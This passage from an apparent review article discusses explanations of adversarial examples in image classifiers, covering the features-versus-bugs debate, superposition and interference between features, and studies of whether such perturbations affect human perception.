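Here f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the ten others and y is the true class. The first term makes f more confident in "airplane", as in an ordinary targeted attack. The second makes the ten others more confident in "dog". The attack therefore favors changes that push only f towards "airplane" over changes that push all eleven networks that way. For L∞ attacks, the step uses only the signs of the bracketed sum.

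Nakkiran tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, and measured how often the examples made a freshly trained network choose the same wrong class. The deterministic relabelling experiment was then repeated with these examples. The last two columns show how often the network trained on them gave ordinary test pictures their true label and how often it gave them the next label.

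| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a fresh network | After relabelling: true label | After relabelling: next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ bound 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ bound 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 bound 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 bound 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The examples hardly affected the fresh networks, even though these were not among the ten that the attack used. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 5% of unaltered pictures. If it spread those errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would choose any given one about 0.6% of the time, so a transfer rate of 0.8% is close to no effect.

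The relabelling experiment also failed. The new network learned that things that look like dogs are called frogs, as a person would have from the same pictures, and it applied this rule to 75.9% of the test pictures. The perturbations evidently didn't teach it to recognise the true classes.

The contrast between 2.5% and 75.9% probably exaggerates how little the perturbations contain of the target class's features. The second term of the attack suppresses those features, but in a picture of a dog it also strengthens whatever the ten other networks use to recognise the dog. A picture labelled "frog" may therefore contain extra evidence of a dog, both visible and faint, which would make it easier for a network to learn to associate a dog's features with the label "frog". Still, a fresh network classified only 0.8% or 1.7% of the pictures as the target class, depending on the attack, so the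 perturbations seem to contain very little that other networks recognise as the target.

Nakkiran concludes that standard PGD finds features, but that "bugs are abundant as well". Nakkiran's attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, so bugs are abundant in the sense that nearly every picture has one within the bound. This doesn't show that ordinary attacks often find them. Nakkiran needed ten extra networks and a second term to steer the search away from features, and ordinary PGD at the same bound produced examples that transferred about half the time.

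Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result. They added Nakkiran's examples to their plot of transfer against how much a new network learns, and the new point fell on the existing trend, with almost no transfer or learning. Nakkiran's attack supports their explanation of transfer but refutes the idea that every adversarial example is a feature.

### Black and white squares

Nakkiran's attack shows that a network trained on photographs has bugs, but the photographs may also contain fragile features. Nakkiran invented a simpler task to show that a network can be fragile even when its data contain no fragile features.

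Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either all white (pixel value 1) or all black (−1), plus random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction. One label in ten is wrong. A classifier that adds up the pixel values and checks the sign tells white from black perfectly, even if an attacker changes every pixel by any amount less than 0.9.

Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to reverse the network's answer on almost every test image. The simple classifier can withstand changes 90 times as large.

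The network was vulnerable because it had memorised wrong labels. About 1,000 of the training images were mislabelled, so a network that matches 99.9% of the labels must have memorised nearly all of the wrong ones. To do that, it has to give opposite answers to two white squares that differ only in their noise, and its output must therefore change steeply over tiny distances. The noise in the pixels also matters, because without it all the white squares would be identical and no network could separate the mislabelled ones. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network had not yet memorised the wrong labels and was robust.

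This is a clear case of fragility caused by training. It doesn't establish how much of the fragility of real image classifiers has the same cause, since photographs in a standard dataset have far fewer wrong labels and differ from one another in many more ways than noise. Engstrom and colleagues accept that the squares demonstrate that overfitting can cause adversarial examples. They also cite the squares to support their own view that the dataset matters, because the same kind of network on the same squares is robust without label noise or overfitting.

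### A definition that every dataset satisfies

Nakkiran had to set aside Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features, which Nakkiran calls "vacuous", to say that the squares have none. Under that definition, every dataset has non-robust features, and every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that matches it on all the data.

One can build such a twin for the squares from the robust feature, the sum of the pixel values. The twin equals the sum on every image the task can produce, but has the opposite sign whenever a pixel falls outside the permitted ranges, 0.9 to 1.1 for white squares and −1.1 to −0.9 for black ones. The two features are therefore equally useful on real data. But an image has 3,072 values, and at least one will almost certainly be within 0.001 of the edge of its range. An attacker can push that value over the edge and reverse the twin's sign. The definition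 therefore counts the twin as useful and non-robust, although nothing about the squares themselves is fragile.

Nakkiran is right that the definition can't distinguish data with fragile patterns from data without them, because it classifies functions, and someone can always invent a fragile function. But Nakkiran doesn't offer a replacement and knows of no satisfactory definition. The claim that the squares have no non-robust features relies on the intuition that any reasonable definition, based only on the data, would support it.

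Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, raised the related problem of "contaminated" features, whose only fragile part is useless. Engstrom and colleagues argue that their experiment rules these out as an explanation. In the deterministic set, the attack would reverse only the useless part. The useful part would still point to the picture's original class, which no longer matches its label, so a network trained on these pictures would do badly on ordinary ones. The network did much better than chance. Engstrom and colleagues say they designed the definitions to describe and predict their experiments, and they leave a more precise account to future work.

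### The two non-claims

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues list two claims that they "did not intend to make":

- "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs." They write that several papers had already proved that vulnerability can come from overfitting, high dimensionality and similar causes, and they thank Nakkiran for pointing out that readers might naturally misunderstand them.
- "Adversarial examples are purely a result of the dataset." A dataset may contain useful, fragile patterns that a particular model never learns. Perhaps only certain architectures can learn the ones that cause adversarial examples.

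Ilyas et al. restate their main thesis as "adversarial examples will not just go away as we fix bugs in our models". This requires only some adversarial examples to come from useful features. The relabelling experiment is good evidence that some do, and nothing in Nakkiran's comment counts against it. The thesis is still important because it means that making a classifier robust requires changing which features it learns as well as reducing its errors.

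The thesis about fixing bugs is much weaker than the claim in the paper's title. A reader who believed that half of all adversarial examples were bugs could accept the thesis, and so could Nakkiran, who writes that we live in both worlds. The reply presents its statements about what the paper did not claim as clarifications. That is fair for the thesis, but "not bugs" is hard to read as "not only bugs", so the title was too strong for the evidence.

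The disclaimer about datasets raises a similar problem. Engstrom and colleagues still argue that no single part of standard training, such as the optimiser or the architecture, fully explains adversarial examples. Their evidence is that networks trained in the standard way on the robustified training set became fairly robust. This rules out the view that these parts make networks fragile on every dataset, but not the more plausible view that they do so on ordinary photographs, perhaps because they favour faint patterns over visible ones when both are available.

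### Checking the reply against Nakkiran's own figures

Nakkiran had suggested that PGD moves partly in useful directions and partly in random ones, so some features of the target class leak into the picture. Engstrom and colleagues answered that if the leak were small, a network trained on the deterministic set would mostly give ordinary pictures the next label on the list. Their network instead gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the next label 16.2% of the time.

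Nakkiran's results with ordinary PGD, published in the comment Engstrom and colleagues were answering, don't consistently agree. Under the L2 attack, accuracy was 33.2% on the true labels and 27.3% on the next label, a much smaller margin. Under the L∞ attack, accuracy was higher on the next label, at 40.4% compared with 23.7% on the true labels. By Engstrom and colleagues' test, the network in the L∞ case relied mainly on visible content.

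The size of the perturbation can't explain the differences by itself. Ilyas and colleagues used an L2 bound of 0.5, and Nakkiran used 2.5. An L∞ perturbation of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74, which is between the two. If only length mattered, the L∞ result should also fall between the other two, but visible content did best in the L∞ experiment. The experiments also differed in architecture (ResNet-50 versus ResNet18) and in the number of attack steps (100 versus 10), so the published figures aren't enough to determine the cause.

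Even the L∞ result supports the existence of non-robust features. A network that relied only on visible content would almost never give the true label, as the 2.5% for Nakkiran's own attack shows, but the network in the L∞ experiment gave it 23.7% of the time. The figures don't support a general claim that networks prefer non-robust features to robust ones. Which kind a network prefers depends on the method used to make the adversarial examples, and probably on the network too.

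Nakkiran noted that the experiment also suggests a way to attack training data. Someone who can alter every training picture imperceptibly, while leaving the correct labels in place, could perturb each picture towards the next class on the list. This could teach a network to give ordinary pictures the previous label, so that it labels cats as birds and dogs as deer. Nakkiran infers from Ilyas and colleagues' figures that this would work 43.7% of the time with an L2 bound of 0.5. Nakkiran didn't run this attack, but the inference assumes only that the order of the labels makes no difference.

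### What changed in the paper

Engstrom and colleagues promised to update the paper to state explicitly what it did not claim. In a footnote added to the introduction of the August 2019 version, Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial vulnerability may also have other causes, and cited Nakkiran's examples. After the definitions, they also added a remark about Goh's contaminated features.

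The footnote covers the disclaimer about bugs, and the remark is about the definitions. Neither passage includes the reasoning behind the disclaimer about datasets, which was that a model might fail to learn the fragile features in its data. In the introduction to the May version, Ilyas and colleagues wrote that vulnerability "is rather a property of the dataset". In an appendix to the August version, they described it as "mainly a property of the dataset". "Mainly" allows for other causes, but in their Distill reply they don't say that the dataset is the main one.

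The title stayed the same, and the abstract still contains the words "directly attributed". Many people read only those two parts when deciding whether to cite a paper, and they will see the stronger claim but not the discussion. Adding "many" before "adversarial examples" in the abstract would have prevented this.

### How later papers summarise it

On 23 May, vitalab (2019), a research group that posts notes on papers, published an early summary, which repeats that vulnerability is "rather a property of the dataset" and a "direct result" of sensitivity to useful features. The summary was accurate to the paper as it then stood, and nobody had yet published a statement of what the paper did not claim.

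Some later summaries also leave out the qualifications. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey for people who design defences, says the paper traces adversarial examples to the features of images and not necessarily to flaws in models or training. That is close to the claim about datasets that Engstrom and colleagues had disowned a year earlier. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) repeats the "direct result" claim without the footnote's qualification. It also says the relabelling experiment showed that "standard classification accuracy could be maintained", although on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by a third with random targets and by more than half with deterministic ones.

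*Ignition Phase* (2025), a paper on faster adversarial training, is more careful. It attributes vulnerability "primarily" to non-robust features and describes adversarial examples as "not simply" bugs, which is nearly what Engstrom and colleagues said they meant. *Natural Jammers* (2026) says only that Ilyas and colleagues "famously posited" that adversarial examples arise from non-robust features. This one-sentence summary is consistent with both disclaimers but mentions neither.

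Crawford and colleagues make bugs central to their 2026 paper. They write that the theory of non-robust features "does not address" adversarial examples that don't use such features. This is true of the definitions and experiments, which don't show how common bugs are. But Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged in the footnote that such examples exist, and Crawford and colleagues' advance was to estimate how often they occur.

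These few papers can't show how often researchers misread the original, and even the least precise of them describes the basic idea correctly. Other papers have also continued to model their titles on the original's since the clarification. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, interference between features that a network stores in the same dimensions. One could easily call that interference a bug, since on ordinary inputs it is a small side effect of saving space.

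## Features that share dimensions as a cause of adversarial examples

A neural network layer has a fixed number of neurons, but images contain far more features worth detecting. Many interpretability researchers think a layer can store the extra features by letting them share neurons, which they call superposition. Features that share neurons interfere with one another, and several papers since 2022 argue that attackers exploit this interference.

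In this section, a feature is roughly something a network detects, such as whiskers or a curved edge, and represents as a direction in the space of its neurons' outputs. This definition is narrower than the one in Ilyas and colleagues' paper, where any function of the picture is a feature.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons, so that its state is a point on a plane, and it has to store three features. The most even arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart:

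- whiskers: (1, 0)
- wheels: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feathers: (−0.5, −0.87)

To store a picture, the layer multiplies each feature's direction by the feature's strength and adds the results to get a point. Later layers read a feature by taking the dot product of that point with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the products. The dot product of two directions measures their overlap. Here it is −0.5 for every pair, whereas it would be 0 if the directions were at right angles.

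The layer stores a picture with whiskers at strength 1 and nothing else as the point (1, 0). The readings are 1 for whiskers and −0.5 each for wheels and feathers. If the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, the readings become 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. This works well when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most pictures, because sparse features rarely occur together.

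Now an attacker adds 0.3 of wheels and 0.3 of feathers. The point moves to (0.7, 0), and after negative readings become zero, the readings are 0.7 for whiskers and 0 for both wheels and feathers. The whiskers reading has fallen by almost a third, although the attacker didn't change the whiskers feature directly. In a layer with thousands of features, an attacker can push many of them slightly, and the effects on one reading add up. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation uses the same arithmetic, with pixels in place of features.

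### Where the idea came from

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) connected superposition to adversarial examples. They trained very small networks to compress artificial features into a layer with fewer dimensions than features, then reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

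In a network without superposition, each reconstructed feature depends only on its own input, but superposition makes it depend slightly on many others, so an attacker can alter it by making small changes to those inputs. Elhage and colleagues tested attacks that changed the input by up to 10% of the average input's length. Gradient masking made gradient attacks work poorly on very sparse features, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features stored per dimension.

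If k features are spread evenly over m dimensions, geometry alone would predict that a change of length c can shift the reading of one feature by up to c√(k/m). The maximum squared error in that reading is therefore proportional to the number of features per dimension. More training data wouldn't help, since superposition is the best solution for features this sparse.

Elhage and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition, but they needed attacks 80% as large as the input to eliminate it. They wrote that they were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, and they acknowledged that good explanations that don't involve superposition already existed.

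The count of features per dimension is really the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions, so it depends on the scale of the weights. That scale matters in the toy networks, which use the same weights to store and rebuild the features. But in many classifiers, multiplying a layer's weights by ten would multiply the count by a hundred without changing any labels, which is a good reason not to use the count outside the toy networks. A more serious worry is that an attacker has more features to push when a network stores more of them, so the number of features, rather than their overlap, might cause the vulnerability.

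### Four lines of evidence, one from a real network

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, extended this work in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They list four lines of evidence:

| Kind of network | What they changed | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| None (theoretical argument) | Nothing | Superposition could explain six known facts, including transfer |
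| Toy networks | Superposition, by making features sparser | More superposition made the networks easier to attack |
| Toy networks | Robustness, by adversarial training | The networks stored fewer features per dimension |
| ResNet18 on ImageNet | Robustness, by adversarial training | Indirect signs of less superposition |

The toy networks had 100 features and 20 dimensions. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. Evidently the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

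Nobody can directly count the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of learned directions. The reconstruction should be less accurate when more features share the layer's dimensions. They applied the autoencoders to ResNet18 networks that another group had trained against attacks of different sizes, and found that reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks.

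They could not think of another explanation for this, but a fairly simple one is that a robust network may keep less detail about each picture, which would make its activity easier to rebuild whether or not its features overlap. The description of the measurements also mistakenly gives the last stage of ResNet18 2,048 dimensions instead of 512.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active in the last stage. The average was 126 for ordinary pictures, 128 for pictures attacked with FGSM and 351 for those attacked with PGD. They take the increase under PGD as a sign that attacks exploit interference. But without a count for random noise of the same size, we can't tell whether any sufficiently unfamiliar picture would have this effect.

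In the real network, the researchers changed robustness and measured a proxy for superposition. They acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition and measure the effect on robustness. Adversarial training alters many things about a network, so a drop in superposition could be a side effect of whatever makes the network robust. Their conclusion that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples is well supported for the toy networks, but remains a reasonable hypothesis for real ones.

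### How evidence of a truck can turn a cat into a dog

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, whose first version appeared in October 2025, studied how interference changes a label. Suppose a layer stores the evidence for four classes in two dimensions, with cat opposite truck and dog opposite ship. The network's scores are then:

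- cat score = cat evidence − truck evidence
- dog score = dog evidence − ship evidence

A picture with 1.0 of cat evidence and 0.8 of dog evidence gets the label "cat". If an attacker adds 0.3 of truck evidence, the cat score falls to 0.7 and the network labels it "dog". The picture still has more evidence for a cat than for anything else, so its true class hasn't changed.

The earlier triangle can't be fooled this way. With three classes 120 degrees apart, each class's score is 1.5 times its evidence minus half of the total evidence, so the class with the most evidence always scores highest. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient, though not necessary, for adversarial vulnerability. The triangle shows that it isn't sufficient in every arrangement, but they do establish that superposition can produce adversarial examples on its own.

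The artificial task works like the four-class example. Each input is evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the most total evidence, so it can be recalculated after every attack. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, but attacks succeeded when it had fewer. This largely answers the worry about the number of features, because a network can have many classes and still be safe if their directions don't overlap.

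They also derived the most effective attack. To move a picture from class s to class t, the attacker should change the evidence for class i in proportion to

vᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ)

where vᵢ is the direction in which the layer stores evidence for class i, and the w's are the directions from which it reads the scores. In the four-class example, the best attack from cat to dog lowers cat, raises dog, raises truck and lowers ship, all by the same amount. Half of the changes are to classes that have nothing to do with cats or dogs.

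PGD found almost exactly these attacks. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the match was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This is unsurprising, because PGD follows the gradient and most of these networks were linear. The case without overlap is better evidence about the cause.

The theory predicts that an attack will transfer between two networks if their features overlap in the same way, even if one network's whole arrangement is a rotated copy of the other's. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with seven classes in two dimensions by changing which kinds of evidence tended to occur together:

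| Evidence in the training data | Arrangements in different networks | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Varied widely | 5% |
| Correlated in pairs | Partly alike | 33% |
| Correlated in a cycle across all classes | Nearly identical | 98% |

Networks tend to arrange features so that those that often occur together interfere less. Strong correlations between features therefore leave few possible arrangements. Photographs contain many such correlations, so networks trained on photographs would tend to arrange features similarly, which would explain why adversarial examples often transfer between these networks.

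Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final scores. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps between the class directions to predict how the perturbation would affect the eight classes that were neither its source nor its target. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. Strong regularisation, which made an ordinary layer behave as if it had only about six dimensions, also produced a high correlation (0.79).

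The theory predicts attacks well in networks with too few dimensions for their features. But accuracy was also only 58.7% with two dimensions, compared with 89.3% with ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, where the overlaps predicted little. A typical CIFAR-10 network has hundreds of dimensions in its last layer for ten classes, so if superposition makes it vulnerable, the overlap must be among features in earlier layers, which these experiments mostly don't measure. On ImageNet, however, a ResNet18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable.

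### A rival to the feature account, or its mechanism?

Ilyas and colleagues trace adversarial examples to useful but fragile patterns in the data. The superposition account is about how a network stores what it has learned, so both could be true. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combines the two accounts by arguing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same space.

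Elimadi used toy networks like those of Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. To test which features a network drops, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity. The ordinary network dropped none of the 100 features at the two highest levels of sparsity.

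The match is exact, but the design made it very likely. The attack could change the input by 10% of its average length, or roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker could therefore erase any weak feature, and a network could do little except ignore it. These networks also have no labels to predict, so "non-robust" here means only that a feature is weak, not that it helps with classification. Elimadi acknowledges that the setting is an approximation and that real networks still need testing. The result shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but not that it explains what happens in image classifiers.

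The two accounts compete in other respects. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, no class's evidence is more fragile than any other's, and a network with enough dimensions has no adversarial examples. The fragility comes from a shortage of dimensions, so it counts as a bug in Nakkiran's contrast between two worlds. These attacks can still transfer 98% of the time. Networks trained on similar data can share interference as well as useful patterns, so transfer alone doesn't show that a perturbation contains a useful pattern. This weakens Crawford and colleagues' assumption that if copies of a network share something, it is a feature of the data.

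The superposition account also has to explain how a network trained on relabelled adversarial examples learns to classify ordinary pictures. Gorton and Lewis answer that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. The four-class example makes this plausible, because the attack from cat to dog adds interfering truck evidence but also dog evidence, which could teach a new network something true about dogs. On this view, a single perturbation can be partly a feature and partly a bug. Repeating the relabelling experiment on networks with different amounts of superposition would show whether perturbations contain enough useful evidence to explain the result.

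### Width, depth and adversarial training

If superposition causes fragility, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They ran a sparse autoencoder on each layer and calculated every feature's share p of the total activity. The effective number of features is then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

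If 100 features are equally active, F is 100. If one of them accounts for nearly all the activity, F is close to 1. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

Adversarial training increased F in networks that distinguished two classes, at most doubling it, but reduced it by as much as 60% in networks with ten classes. Single-layer networks with 8 neurons lost features, while those with 512 gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features and the late layers gained up to four times as many, although the gain disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

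Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds features when a network has spare capacity and removes them when it doesn't. That contradicts the simple prediction, but it needn't contradict Gorton and Lewis' result on ImageNet, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes demand much more of a ResNet18 than CIFAR-10's ten. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether superposition causes fragility. F measures how many features are in use but not how they overlap, and in the four-class and three-class examples the overlap determines whether an attack can succeed.

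AI safety researchers have also argued online about whether the effect of network shape is evidence against the superposition account. Critics reason that narrow layers have less room for features, so under this account a deep, narrow network should be more crowded, and easier to fool, than a shallow, wide one with the same accuracy and number of weights. Experiments from 2022 found the opposite. A defender replied that two networks with the same features and number of neurons should have about the same amount of superposition, whatever their shape. The critics answered that each layer still has to carry the information about the picture, so a narrow layer must hold more per neuron.

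The comparison is less clear than either side suggests. Four layers of 200 neurons and sixteen layers of 100 both have roughly 160,000 weights, but the narrow network has 1,600 neurons and the wide one 800, so the narrow network has less room for features in each layer but more overall. Which of these matters depends on whether every layer has to hold the same features or different layers can hold different ones, and we can't tell that from accuracy and weight counts. The 2022 result is evidence against the claim that narrow layers always make a network fragile. Using it as evidence against superposition as a cause of adversarial examples would require measuring superposition in both kinds of network.

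### Neurons with one job

Researchers proposed superposition to explain why many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. Late in 2026, several of them reported that most neurons don't respond this way. In an informal October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In a November study from Anthropic, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Owen Lewis, who wrote the 2025 superposition paper with Gorton, also describe neurons as sparse and predictable in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

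These findings don't rule out superposition across neurons. Suppose a neuron responds with a weight of 1 to its main feature and a weight of 0.05, positive or negative, to each of 400 others. In an ordinary picture, few of the 400 are present and their effects mostly cancel, so the neuron appears to respond only to its main feature. An attacker who pushes all 401 features by 0.01, each in the most harmful direction, changes the neuron's output by 0.01 through its main feature and by 0.20 through the rest. Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends partly on how one treats weak activations, which such an attack would exploit.

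Concepts can also share dimensions when each neuron represents only one concept. In most language models, the neurons in each layer add their outputs to a shared vector with fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. If every neuron added a different concept to that vector, the concepts would have to overlap. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so facts are spread over neurons even when each neuron is easy to interpret.

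Another of Cammarata's claims poses a greater threat to the superposition account. In the toy models, a network that is short of space packs unrelated features together. Cammarata trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones used broader categories instead, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. If image networks generally do this, the toy models don't accurately describe how they store features, and the evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples is much less relevant to image networks.

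The essay presents a working hypothesis and doesn't test whether these networks are easy to fool, but the networks would make that test possible. They are based on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which labelled the panda a gibbon. Cammarata reports that improving the architecture, while keeping the same size and training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. If PGD fools the improved network as easily as the original, the hard-to-interpret neurons in that layer weren't what made the original easy to fool.

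## Whether people are affected by the same images

In his article for general readers, Goodfellow argued that we already know human brains don't make the same mistakes as models. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, he reasoned, so if brains erred in the same way, pictures like the altered panda would be optical illusions for us, but we still see a panda.

The argument was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but a casual look is a poor test for a weak effect. Someone who sees a panda in the altered image may still be very slightly more inclined to say "gibbon" than they would be with the original. The argument also covers only mistakes that people share with networks. Nakkiran later made examples that fool one network and almost no others, so people could have adversarial examples of their own even if none made for a network fooled them. Goodfellow later co-wrote two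 studies that tested people under controlled conditions, and both found an effect.

### A fifteenth of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tried to make perturbations that would also fool people. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one. They also gave each network a first layer that imitates the eye by blurring the picture away from its centre. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, four times the usual bound for CIFAR-10. People can see a change of that size, but it normally leaves no doubt about what the picture shows.

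In each trial, the 38 participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". People made some mistakes at this speed even on unaltered pictures, which made a small increase in errors easier to detect. In some trials, the researchers added the perturbation upside down. This degrades the picture about as much as adding it upright, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

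| Pair of classes | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with the upside-down perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The effect was small. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues seem to report the same sessions in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), since the numbers of participants match in every group. They estimate that the perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with its upside-down version.

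In another set of trials, neither answer was correct. A person might see an airplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the targeted class significantly more than half of the time for all three pairs. This is better evidence than the extra errors, because a perturbation that only made the image harder to recognise would not favour either answer. The bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

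Elsayed and colleagues mention the time limit in their title and say the perturbations generally don't change what people see when they have no time limit. They offer two explanations for why people with more time resist the perturbations. The human visual system has many feedback and sideways connections that these networks lack, which may make people more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to different perturbations that attacks on such networks don't find. The experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

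It is not entirely clear why the hurried participants made mistakes. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was still 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped version. They acknowledge that part of the original effect may come from the perturbation covering important parts of the animal.

### Guessing a machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes surprisingly, and asked them to guess the labels. The first of their eight experiments used 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images. Participants chose between the machine's label and one taken from another picture, and picked the machine's 74% of the time. Later experiments included altered pictures of real things: handwritten digits, photographs with a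 small noisy patch in one corner, and computer-generated objects with a misleading texture. In every experiment, at least 81% of participants did better than chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that doing better than chance can mean very little. In one experiment, participants chose among 48 labels for each of 48 pictures, so guessing would give one match on average. Anyone with two matches counted as agreeing with the machine, as did half of those with one. By this method, 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with it. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of answers that matched the machine's:

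| Pictures | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned fooling images | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned fooling images | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images that look like static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading texture | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

People still beat chance throughout, and Dujmović and colleagues tested why. They offered people four labels for each of ten patterned images. When the three wrong labels were picked at random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. When the wrong labels shared a visible feature with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, the network calls one image of a glowing orange curve a volcano. People can rule out most random alternatives from the colour alone, but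 not "lighter", "missile" or "table lamp". Agreement on new static-like images, made with a standard gradient method, was no better than chance.

This test was deliberately hard, because the researchers chose the competing labels by eye for their resemblance to the image. It shows that agreement between people and networks depends heavily on the labels offered, but it doesn't show that they have nothing in common. Still, the network was over 99% confident in "volcano" with all 999 other ImageNet labels available, including the confusing ones, so it must have been relying on something that people either don't see or don't use.

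Even if people guessed all of a network's labels correctly, this would not show that they see the objects those labels name. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a daisy "jaguar" because of a noisy patch in the corner. A participant may notice that the patch looks a bit like a jaguar and guess correctly, without mistaking the flower for an animal. In the digits experiment, participants couldn't choose the digit they saw. Zhou and Firestone also make this distinction, noting that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is one. They add that a network's output can't reflect the difference, because it has to be a label.

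To show that an adversarial example fools a person, an experimenter has to offer the right answer and see the person reject it. Elsayed and colleagues' cat-and-dog trials did this, but the guessing experiments didn't. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could find the gibbon in the panda picture even if asked to choose between two labels. They thought any such failure might be due to the limits of eyesight and screens and have little to do with how people recognise objects.

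### Faint changes without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested much fainter perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255, and let people look for as long as they liked. Each trial showed two altered copies of the same picture side by side, such as an omelette with one copy perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials, participants had to choose the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. Anyone who preferred the sharper copy would have chosen it in both kinds of block, so only sensitivity to the particular perturbation could produce the predicted pattern.

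That pattern appeared in all four pairs of target classes. At 2/255, the 389 participants chose the predicted copy 52% of the time, a statistically reliable difference from 50%. A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If every choice was either determined by the perturbation or a coin toss, the perturbation would have determined about 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's.

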